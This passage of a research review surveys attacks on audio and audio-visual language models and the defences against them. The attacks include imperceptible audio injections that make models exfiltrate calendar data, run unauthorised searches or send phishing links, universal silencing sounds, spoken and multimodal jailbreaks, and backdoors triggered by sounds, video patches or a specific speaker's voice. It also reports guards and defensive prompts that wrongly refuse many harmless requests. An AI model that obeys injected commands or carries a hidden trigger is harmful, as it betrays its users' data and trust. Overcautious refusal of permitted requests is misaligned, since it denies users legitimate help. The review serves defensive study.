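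As in the PandaGPT examples, the perturbation makes the model's reply contain the attacker's text. The attacker computes it for one recording and many possible user requests, so it is universal across requests but not across recordings. Perturbations computed for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the attacker's goal, while those computed for many requests worked on more than 77%.

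The researchers attacked 13 open models with up to nine billion parameters, using 15-second recordings and 100 new requests per test. They tried to make the models claim to hear nothing, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona or misuse a tool. The paper reports average success rates between 84% and 94% for the first five goals across all 13 models. The highest and lowest averages came from the three models that could use tools. The attack made them run an unauthorised web search 96% of the time, and read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker 79% of the time.

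These averages include one exception, SpeechGPT, which the attack controlled only 15% to 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its coarse representation of sound. SpeechGPT converts audio into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, whereas two other models that use audio tokens have more than 16,300. A slight change to the waveform therefore has fewer ways to alter what SpeechGPT's language model receives.

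The attack was also less effective in longer recordings. When the researchers altered only 15 seconds of a clip, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute one. They ran this test on the smallest of the 13 models and aimed to make it say that it heard nothing, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a calendar theft would work inside an hour-long podcast.

The evidence that the perturbation is imperceptible is weaker than the evidence that the attack works. AudioHijack shapes its changes to resemble the echo of a room. The average signal-to-noise ratio was at least 28.6 dB for speech, other sounds and music, so the perturbation had at most about a seven-hundredth of the signal's power. But Chen and colleagues measured this against a copy of the recording to which they had already added ordinary echo, so the figure leaves out the echo. They ran no listening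 test. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* nevertheless calls the altered audio completely undetectable to the human ear. An article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, refers to frequencies that people cannot hear. Chen and colleagues themselves claim that the result sounds like a natural recording with some reverberation.

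### Whether it reached closed services

The two articles also disagree about what kind of system was vulnerable. Futurism reports that the researchers could attack only open models, but that this was enough to affect Microsoft and Mistral products built on them. Rzeczpospolita describes the Microsoft and Mistral systems as closed and says the attack carried over to them without difficulty.

The paper supports Futurism's account. Chen and colleagues attacked three commercial services through their public interfaces: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure, and Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small. They had local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, and Mistral describes the Voxtral family as open-source. They attacked Voxtral Small with recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a smaller language model. They did not attack any closed model from OpenAI,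 Google or Anthropic.

| Success rate (%) | Azure, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

For each goal, the researchers used 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model, so an untested recording would succeed less often. Even so, many of these attacks failed on the services, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families remains insufficient. The Voxtral Small column is the most worrying because it shows that a public encoder can make a product vulnerable even when the attacker lacks the product's language model.

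Mistral did not respond. Microsoft, in a reply that Futurism quotes from IEEE Spectrum, thanked the researchers and described the study as testing "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that models usually run inside larger applications, and that it gives developers tools to add further protection. Microsoft has a point, since the paper lists the lack of tests on complete platforms and devices among its limitations. But Microsoft did not dispute the results in its reply, and it leaves developers to add the protection themselves.

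### The defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that added a warning to Voxtral Mini's prompt, with one example of a normal exchange and one of an injected command. The attack's success fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six goals, and by more for the other two, refusals and phishing links. Rzeczpospolita reports that several defences together reduced the attack's success by only about 7%, but in the paper that figure comes from this single defence on this one model.

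Another defence prompted the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, presumably because such replies look like ordinary failures.

Two detectors compared the model's output before and after a change to the input. Each detector's score is the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector that hid some of the audio tokens from the model scored between 0.71 and 0.85. WaveGuard, which was designed for speech recognisers and filters or resamples the waveform, scored below 0.6.

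The best detector compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request as it generated a reply. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The 98% figure depends on how common attacks are. If half the test recordings contained attacks, the detector falsely flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one recording in 10,000 contained an attack, it would raise roughly 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

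Chen and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, that drew less of the model's attention to the recording. The detector's catch rate dropped to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. Attention is still the most promising signal they found, but an attacker who accepts a slightly less reliable attack has a much better chance of avoiding detection.

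### One sound for any recording

AudioHijack needs a new search for each recording. Ma and colleagues avoided this by computing a single 3.2-second sound that is played before any recording. With this sound added, Qwen2-Audio, an open speech model, produced no output for 99.9% of English test recordings, at least 96% of recordings from three other English collections, and 74% of German recordings. *SoundBreak*'s perturbations, by contrast, rarely worked on clips unlike those used to compute them.

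A sound that silences a model can hide a recording from any moderation system that relies on the transcript. Another of Ma and colleagues' sounds comes closer to an injected instruction because it overrides the user's written task. When they asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, it normally did so about four times out of five. When the sound was added before the speech, the model transcribed the speech in English instead, almost as accurately as when they asked for a transcription, with a word error rate of 6.3% compared with 5.2%.

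The same method can target certain speakers. One sound silenced 92.2% of recordings of women but also 14.7% of those of men. Another silenced 92.6% of Chinese recordings and none of the English ones, although it made the English transcripts less accurate.

The second model, Granite-Speech, was harder to silence. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of recordings when the model chose the most likely token at each step, but on only 46% when it compared several candidate sentences before answering. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a default setting that favours longer outputs. They computed all these sounds with access to the model weights and tested them as digital files.

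### What a room does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker attack has to survive the trip to the microphone. Walls and furniture reflect the sound, so each recorded sample mixes the current sound with earlier ones:

recorded(t) = Σₖ h(k) · x(t − k) + noise(t)

Here x is the sound that the loudspeaker plays, and h(k) is the strength of the part that arrives k samples late. At 16,000 samples a second, a reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 160 samples late. Suppose the attack needs a change of +0.001 at one sample, and the perturbation 160 samples earlier was −0.001. A reflection with 60% of the original strength reduces the change to +0.0004.

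Small loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies poorly. A phone or an online service may also compress the recording, discarding detail that listeners would hardly miss but that can make up most of a quiet perturbation. The attacker also doesn't know exactly when the recording will start.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, computed short noises that made Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". These noises worked every time when given to the model as digital files. The researchers then played noises through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded them on an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. Noises computed without allowing for playback never worked in this test, but the success rate reached 100% when they simulated delays, background noise and lost frequencies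 while computing the noises.

That result shows that an attack through the air is possible, but not how often one would work. The 100% refers to ten replies generated with different random seeds, not to tests in ten rooms or on ten phones. The noise was played without any user speech, and the model only wrote the phrase, without deleting or sending anything. In a separate test, the researchers played noise alongside recorded speech to make the model transcribe the speech incorrectly. This noise disrupted transcription more than random noise of similar loudness did.

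Changing the sampling rate of the phone's recording stopped the "Hey Qwen" attack, as did passing the recording through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, but telling the model to ignore background noise did not. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected the two successful defences could include them in the search, as the researchers had included delays. They did not test such an attack, so the evidence covers only attackers who don't know about the defences.

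### How much danger this poses

AudioHijack and the attacks by Ma and Sadasivan require a model's weights, so they are limited to open models and their close relatives. Liu and colleagues used neither weights nor gradients. They mixed disguised speech into the user's own, making it inaudible, hard to understand or easy to ignore, for instance by using a foreign language. On average, this worked 69.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model. The tools in this test were simulated, and they caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions. They also tried some of the attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in assistant, and describe their physical tests as evidence from individual cases.

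Their defence separates the overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks without a stored sample of the user's voice, but it raised more false alarms when many people were talking, as they might be in a busy kitchen or office.

The damage an injected command can do depends on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that only transcribes meetings can produce a false transcript, while one with access to email can send private data to a stranger. A developer can limit the damage without detecting the attack, by withholding tools that the task doesn't require and having the assistant ask the user to approve risky actions.

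AudioHijack's results give some support for requiring the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. Voxtral Mini often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the stolen calendar entries, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models. The prompt came from the model rather than the application's code, so an attacker might be able to suppress it. A check in the code would be harder to bypass, especially if the user has to tap the screen, because a spoken "yes" would arrive through the same microphone as the attack. Confirmation does not protect against false statements or phishing links, which need no permissions because the user acts on them.

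## Harmful requests delivered as speech or video

Here the attacker is the user, who asks for something the model should refuse, rather than a third party as in AudioHijack. Models learn to refuse through safety training, which pairs harmful requests with the responses developers want. Most of this material is text. When *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making audio-visual language models safer, the only training datasets available contained either text alone or images with text. A model trained on such data may refuse a written request but answer the same request when the user reads it aloud, shows it in a video or splits it between inputs.

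### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation is that the training data contained hardly any harmful requests as sound or video, so the model doesn't apply what it learned about refusing. The other is that the weakness carries over from text. If the model turns spoken words into much the same internal vectors as written ones, a request that gets past its safety training in writing will also get past it in speech.

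Giving the same model the same request in both forms helps to tell these explanations apart. If the cause is missing data, the model should fail more often in the new modality than in text, and safety training in that modality should narrow the gap. If the weakness carries over from text, the failure rates should be similar, and better training on text should lower both. Both causes can also be present. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests in writing, and answers those 10 and another 20 in speech. A weakness in text can't explain the additional 20. Researchers also have to check that the model understood the request, because a model that mishears it may give a harmless answer by accident.

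### The same request in writing and in speech

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how 12 models that accept audio responded to 246 harmful requests, each presented both as text and as synthetic speech. GPT-4o graded the replies.

| Harmful answers (%) | Written request | Spoken request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 |
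| Average of 12 models | 17.0 | 21.5 |

LLaMA-Omni accounts for almost the whole average gap of 4.5 points. For the other 11 models the average gap is only about 0.4 points, because some did worse in speech and others in writing. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM did worse in writing, which Peng and colleagues attribute to their poor grasp of speech, so their lower rates for spoken requests say little about their safety. (Another table in the paper gives GLM-4-Voice 26.4% for spoken requests, but the average of 21.5% works out only with 19.5%.)

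Peng and colleagues also plotted the last-layer vectors of three models. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when written but a single group when spoken, which fits the missing-data explanation. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken requests also formed separate groups. *SARSteer* (2025) describes the same separation in every layer of Qwen2-Audio, but its method for making the model refuse more often relies on a signal taken from text. Distinguishing harmful speech from harmless speech therefore seems to be a different ability from refusing harmful requests, and refusal may depend more on training in text.

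GLM-4-Voice fits the other explanation. It responds to the two forms in almost the same way, and its failure rate in each is more than two and a half times Qwen2-Audio's. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that closer alignment between modalities can transfer weaknesses from text to audio.

A recording also conveys information that a transcript leaves out. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often answered as usual when the risk came from the speaker or the surroundings. The leading models could usually identify such a cue when asked, and they responded appropriately when the same cue was put into words. Missing training data is the more plausible explanation here, since text-based training gives a model little practice in acting on anything it hears besides the words.

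### Requests that combine sound and picture

Pan and colleagues turned each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, ranging from plain text to combinations of video, speech and text, for a total of 23,328 tests. They tested 11 models and used a panel of five language models to judge the replies. They also asked each tested model to describe what it had received, and counted a reply only if the model had understood the input.

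Their safety score combines two rates. If H is the share of understood requests that received a harmful answer and R is the share that the model refused, the score is

S = (1 − H)(1 + 0.5R) / 1.5

A model that never gives a harmful answer scores 1 if it refuses every request and 0.67 if it refuses none. A second score measures consistency:

C = e^(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. C is 1 when a model is equally safe in every form.

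| | One input | Text and one other input | Text, sound and picture | Average safety | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

All 11 models were least safe on average when text, sound and picture were combined. Both the sound and the picture conveyed the harmful request in these tests, so the models had more evidence of harm, yet they refused less reliably. This is further evidence against the redundancy argument. The size of the drop is less certain, because a model's score for each form of input covers only the requests it understood in that form.

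Pan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro and report an average of 0.78, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, applying the formula to the model's own rates gives only about 0.69. Even with the lower figure, it is one of three models that scored above 0.6 on both measures, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni.

### Whether more training data closes the gap

Pan and colleagues also tested the missing-data explanation by giving MiniCPM-o 2.6 further safety training. The table shows results for two of their datasets, HH-Harmless (text only) and VLGuard (images with text).

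| Harmful answers (%) | Text | Image and text | Sound and text | Image, sound and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.62 | 62.32 | 49.75 | 61.30 |
| After HH-Harmless | 5.72 | 40.48 | 26.82 | 40.14 |
| After VLGuard | 5.62 | 13.56 | 16.87 | 25.20 |

Neither dataset contains any sound, yet training on VLGuard cut harmful answers to spoken requests by two-thirds. Refusal learned in one modality evidently carries over to others, but only partly, since each dataset closed the largest share of the gap to a perfect safety score in the modality it covered.

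The researchers then converted both datasets into other forms, including speech, so that the training matched the test. The converted datasets did only slightly better than the originals, so missing data is probably not the whole problem. They closed the smallest share of the gap when image, sound and text were combined. The experiment covers only one model, whose safety was weak to begin with, but it suggests that developers can't solve the problem just by converting their existing training data into speech.

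### Refusing consistently and refusing often

A model can be consistent without being safe. Unified-IO2 is the most consistent model in the study, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across the 24 forms, because it is unsafe in all of them. It gave harmful answers to roughly 60% of the requests it understood. VITA-1.5 has the highest standard deviation of the 11 models, about 0.17. It refused 82% of requests that came through a single input and gave harmful answers to only 5%, but when requests combined text, sound and picture, it refused 47% and gave harmful answers to 37%. An attacker needs to find only one form that works, so a developer who tested VITA-1.5 with single inputs alone would wrongly think it one of the safest models available.

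A model that refuses everything could get a perfect score for both safety and consistency, since all 972 original requests are harmful. A test also has to include harmless requests to detect such a model.

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech. They tried five kinds of attack, some of which changed the wording of a request and others the voice or the recording. They compared VoiceShield, a guard model that screens the recording before the main model receives it, with a second defence, an added instruction telling the main model to be careful.

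| Average over ten models (%) | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.1 | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 4.4 | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Defensive instruction | 0.3 | 6.4 | 46.1 |

The instruction lowered attack success by 18.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the VoiceShield guard, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 29.0 points, compared with 13.6. Both defences therefore added about 1.6 or 1.7 points of wrongful refusals for each point of protection, and the instruction mostly provides more of both. The number of harmless requests refused for each attack prevented depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are attacks, the instruction prevents about 18 harmful answers and wrongly refuses about 2,870 more harmless requests.

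VoiceShield worked well against some changes of wording but barely affected the strongest attack, which varied the voice. That attack succeeded 44.1% of the time with VoiceShield and 45.8% without it. It took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3.3 seconds for a plain request, so the result is more relevant to the worst case than to casual misuse. VoiceShield's check took only 0.14 seconds. The comparison excludes commercial voice assistants and attacks designed with either defence in mind.

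### Guard models that listen

A guard can also check the main model's reply, which works the same way however the request arrived. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a text filter called LLaMA-Guard cut harmful answers to plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, with little effect on ordinary questions. Against the strongest attack, it lowered the success rate only from 96.2% to 81.0%.

SALMONN-Guard checks a request before it reaches the main model. It judges speech, other sounds and any text together, then either refuses the request or passes it on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general audio-visual language model. They trained both the audio encoder and the language model on about 10,000 examples in which the harm lay in overlapping speech, background sounds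 or a conversation.

On the test set, the attack success rate was 92.83% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before this training and 11.32% after it, compared with 66.75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's abstract gives the guard's rate as about 20%, but 11.32% is the correct average across the three kinds of test if the sample sizes printed for two of them were swapped.

"Success" has two meanings in these figures. In the overlapping-speech and background-sound tests, the model only had to classify a recording as suitable to play or not, and an attack succeeded if the model missed the harm. Gemini's 88.56% for background sounds is therefore the rate at which it missed harmful content. Only the conversation tests measured whether a model would help with something harmful, and attacks there succeeded 87.02% of the time against the original Qwen model, 63.93% against Gemini and 14.08% against SALMONN-Guard.

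The guard had an advantage because it had trained on the same three kinds of recording. It also did well against two kinds of attack from *JALMBench* that it had not trained on, which succeeded 0% and 3% of the time, compared with 13.41% and 23% against Gemini. It raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, though no model in the comparison had a false-alarm rate above 5%, including those that missed nearly all the harm.

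Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, tested guards much more thoroughly on harmless material. Their benchmark has about 184,000 samples from 37 sources and covers seven general models and eight dedicated guards, but not SALMONN-Guard. The next table gives error rates on ordinary harmless inputs for two of the guards, both built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and two general models.

| Harmless inputs wrongly flagged (%) | Text | Images | Speech | Video |
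|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 1 | 21 | 37 | 47 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A test in text alone would not have revealed GuardReasoner's problem. OmniGuard seldom interferes with harmless inputs but is worse at detecting jailbreaks, scoring 60.6 out of 100 compared with GuardReasoner's 80.3. MiMo-V2.5, a general model without guard training, had the best overall result, but it has 311 billion parameters, while the two guards have seven billion.

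Some guards react to things other than harm. When the researchers paired harmless videos with harmless questions worded like known attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 59% of them. When they replaced the content of harmful inputs with blank images or silence, a guard called MultiGuard still flagged 79% of the blank images and 84% of the silent recordings. MultiGuard had the highest jailbreak-detection score, 95.2, but part of that score probably reflects a tendency to flag certain kinds of request whatever they contain. Further training can create this tendency. After Wang and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 4.5 as a guard, it caught far more jailbreaks, but its false alarm rate on silent recordings rose from 0% to 96%.

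Harmful video was the hardest to detect. The systems caught an average of 42% of harmful videos presented without text or sound, compared with 86% of harmful text and 90% of harmful audio. Excluding MultiGuard and the smallest Qwen model, which also flagged most blank inputs, lowers the video average to 31%. Wang and colleagues trained two guards without any video, and the share of harmful videos they caught still rose from 13% to 46% and from 15% to 51%. OmniGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B were trained on video but caught only 26% and 8%, less than the 38% that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B caught without being trained as a guard.

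## Backdoors triggered by sound or video

A backdoor is a hidden rule, trained into a model before deployment, that makes the model produce an output chosen by the attacker when it detects a trigger. The trigger can be a tone, a car horn, a patch in the corner of a video or one person's voice. Attackers can get the access they need fairly easily. Wen and colleagues point out that developers rely on third-party datasets and models because good audio-visual data and computing power are scarce.

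Backdoor attacks differ in how much access the attacker has. In *GDBack* (2026), an attack on speaker identification, the attacker alters and relabels a small share of the training recordings but never touches the model. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the victim hands the whole training job to the attacker, then accepts the finished model if it does well on a private set of test clips.

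### How training plants the rule

Let x be a clean clip with the correct label y. Let G(x) be a clip with the trigger added, and t the label the attacker wants. Training on the poisoned dataset looks for weights θ that

minimise Σ L(F(x; θ), y) + Σ L(F(G(x); θ), t)

where the first sum runs over the clean clips and the second over the poisoned ones. The poisoning rate is the share of the dataset that the attacker has poisoned.

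In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger and training adjusts the model's weights to respond to it, whereas an adversarial perturbation must be designed for weights that are already fixed. The trigger isn't limited by a perturbation budget ε, so it can be loud as long as nobody finds it suspicious.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clips in ten categories. An attacker takes 100 clips without a violin, adds the same faint bell to each and labels them all "violin", for a poisoning rate of 1%. Early in training, the model gives each of these clips a 5% probability of being a violin. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, which is about 3 here, so the poisoned clips add

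100 × 3 / 10,000 = 0.03

to the average loss. The model can remove nearly all of this by treating the bell as a sign of a violin. Since no clean clip contains the bell, the rule costs nothing on the other 9,900.

The rule is just as hard to detect in testing. A model that normally gets 90% of clips right will score about 90% on 1,000 clean test clips, because none of them contains the bell. If one did, the score would fall by at most 0.1 points, and a score based on 1,000 clips typically varies by about one point by chance. Adding the bell to the test clips would expose the backdoor immediately, but the tester has no reason to try it.

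Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, tested backdoors on real recordings of spoken commands and digits. They poisoned 1% of the training data, or 247 recordings, by adding random noise, an everyday sound or a high-pitched pulse as a trigger. The triggers worked more than 99% of the time on two small networks, and the change in accuracy on clean recordings ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 1.9-point gain. The pulse had a frequency of 6 kHz, which people can hear, although Xin and Lv call it ultrasonic and inaudible. A file with 16,000 samples a second cannot hold a truly ultrasonic tone, because its limit is 8 kHz.

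### Triggers in the picture, the sound or both

Hammoud and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that recognise actions in video, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Five of their triggers came from work on still images, including a small patch, a faint striped pattern and a slight warping of the frame. Three others imitated the ordinary faults of lagging frames, compression glitches and motion blur. On Kinetics-Sounds, the triggers worked between 95% and 100% of the time. The clean network was 81.4% accurate, and every backdoored one scored slightly higher.

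Frame sampling hinders backdoors as well as perturbations, because the model may not process the frames that carry the trigger. Hammoud and colleagues varied how many of 32 frames carried the trigger during training. Training with one triggered frame gave the most reliable backdoor overall, presumably because the network had learned to react to the weakest version of the trigger.

They then combined backdoored and clean networks for sound and video in two ways. Early fusion trained a classifier on the joined features of both networks. Late fusion combined the raw scores from each network's separate prediction. The sound triggers were a quiet tone and a band of high-pitched noise.

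| Trigger success on Kinetics-Sounds (%) | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only (two triggers) | 71.0–77.9 | 92.2–93.7 |
| Video only (eight triggers) | 63.4–75.1 | 98.2–99.8 |
| Both (16 combinations) | 99.3–100 | 99.8–100 |

Clean accuracy never changed by more than three points. With early fusion, a trigger in one modality worked almost as well as triggers in both, which is more evidence against the redundancy argument. A classifier trained on joined features can learn to base its output on the trigger, whatever the other modality contains.

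Late fusion gave some protection. The sound network was only 49% accurate on clean clips, yet its clean scores still stopped at least a quarter of the video triggers. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a developer could outsource only the modality that is most expensive to train, train the other in-house and fuse them late. But most of the attacks would still have succeeded. An attacker who expected this defence could also train the outsourced network to give the target label a much higher raw score whenever the trigger appears. Hammoud and colleagues did not test this.

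### Everyday sounds and whole sentences

Most work on audio backdoors has dealt with classifiers. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025), which extends the attack to audio language models, describes earlier attacks as simple misclassification. An attacker has more options with a speech recogniser because it outputs a sentence rather than a class label.

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagined a company that downloads a poisoned dataset of spoken commands and uses it to fine-tune Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for controlling a robotic vehicle. In some recordings, a finger snap, car horn, forklift alarm or hydraulic lift accompanies the speech, and the transcript contains an extra command such as "shut down". The researchers ran 500 fine-tuning sessions on the smallest version of Whisper, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%.

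With 5% of the training clips poisoned, or about 85 of 1,700, the sounds produced the extra command around 90% of the time when they came before or after speech. The hydraulic lift sound on its own produced it barely 60% of the time, perhaps because it resembled the factory noise in the clean training clips. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point. All the tests used digital files.

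An everyday sound used as a trigger can also activate the backdoor without the attacker. A forklift reversing nearby could shut the vehicle down, and its owner would probably look for an ordinary fault. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, consider this an advantage for an attacker who wants disruption. An attacker who wants to control the timing would need a rarer sound.

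### One person's voice

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no added sound. The attacker tampers with a speech model during fine-tuning, first training it to tell speakers apart and then linking one speaker to a chosen output. The backdoor then activates whenever that person talks. The words are ordinary, so a correct transcript would not reveal the trigger.

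Zorz (2026), in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, reports that a couple of minutes of the target's recorded speech are enough. The paper supports this, although the researchers added 18 minutes of cloned speech to the two minutes of real speech. Without the cloned speech, success on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 72.6%. Using four or six minutes of real speech made almost no difference, and the researchers did not test less than two.

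The next table shows results for the actor Judi Dench, with "I am hacked" as the chosen output. FLEURS is a standard speech benchmark that does not include her.

| | Success on her speech (%) | False alarms, other celebrities (%) | False alarms, FLEURS (%) | Word error rate on FLEURS (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 → 13.2 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 → 10.3 |
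| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 5.9 → 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 | 3.8 | 19.5 | 9.9 → 26.3 |

Unlike the bell attack, this one noticeably damaged three of the four models. Whisper never produced the attacker's phrase on FLEURS, but its error rate nearly doubled, so the extra training seems to have harmed its general ability. Comparing the tampered model with the original on this benchmark would have revealed the problem. The tampering would have been much harder to detect in Parakeet, a speech recogniser from Nvidia.

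Dench was also the easiest target. On Whisper-medium, average success for four other actors ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%, and results varied a good deal between training runs. Limiting Dench's recordings to the telephone frequency range lowered average success to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points over three runs, so the backdoor must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others.

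The backdoor can also change transcripts in other ways. Adding or removing a "not" in Dench's sentences worked 35% of the time. An inserted request for a $5,000 transfer appeared in 93% of her transcripts, and four commercial language models with access to a simulated bank carried out between 48% and 82% of the inserted requests they received. The models received these requests as if they were part of the user's own message.

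### Screening the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned clips before training. In the bell example, someone who checked 300 random clips would have about a 95% chance of coming across at least one poisoned clip. They would still have to tell sabotage from the accidental labelling mistakes that datasets also contain. Listening to all the training data is impractical for a large model. Whisper's original training data contains more than half a million hours of audio, which would take more than 57 years to play.

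Automatic screening has done poorly on video. Hammoud and colleagues tried activation clustering, which groups clips by the activity they cause inside the network and looks for an unusual group. It found about a third of the clips with artificial triggers and none of those with lagging frames or motion blur. It also flagged 13% to 15% of the clean clips. At those rates, a defender in the bell example would find 34 of the 100 poisoned clips and discard about 1,400 good ones.

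Screening offers no protection against the attack on Dench's voice if the attacker did the fine-tuning, because the victim receives only the finished model.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has the model's weights can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each category, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every input to that category. A category with an unusually small pattern may be the backdoor's target. This method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Hammoud and colleagues point out that the search covers about 4.8 million values for a 32-frame clip (32 × 224 × 224 × 3), compared with 150,000 for a single image. They judged that it would take too much computation and did not run it. A voice trigger is even harder to reconstruct because a voice is not a fixed waveform and a speech recogniser has no short list of categories to check.

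Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean clips, in the hope that these serve only the backdoor. When it was tested, accuracy on clean clips fell to chance while the triggers kept working.

Another approach checks each new input for triggers. STRIP, developed for images, mixes the input with other inputs and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, since a strong trigger will determine the answer in any mixture. Xin and Lv adapted it to speech. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean recordings, it missed between 0% and 16% of the triggered ones, depending on the network and the trigger.

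The assumption that triggers dominate does not always hold. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio backdoors in speaker recognition. STRIP scored 100% when the trigger was an everyday sound but only about 76% when it was a room's echo or an emotional tone of voice, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A method that changes the volume scored no better than guessing, because many audio models even out the volume of each recording first.

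*STEP* adds the opposite check, which makes mild changes such as adding background noise or altering the room echo. These changes should leave a normal answer intact but may disrupt one that depends on a delicate trigger. The combined method averaged 97.9%. When it is set so that the rates of missed triggers and false alarms are equal, both average 4.5%, which is a lot of false alarms for a busy service. The researchers tested classifiers and a speaker-verification system, but no model that generates text.

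Bartolini and colleagues used a voice activity detector, which cuts out everything that is not speech. With suitable settings, it stopped most of their triggers but raised Whisper's word error rate from 1% to about 4%. Averaged over the settings they tried, a car horn directly after speech still worked about 60% of the time.

A filter that removes non-speech doesn't help when the trigger is a voice, so Krčo and colleagues tried disguising the speaker's voice instead. In tests with two of the other actors, this cut the attack's success rate to 13% or less. When the attacker included disguised speech in the fine-tuning data, the rate rose again to between 53% and 99%.

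### Fine-tuning on clean data

A developer can also train the suspect model further on clean data, but this may not remove the backdoor. In the bell example, clean clips do not contain the bell, so the loss does not penalise the hidden rule. The rule disappears only if the new training happens to change the weights it depends on.

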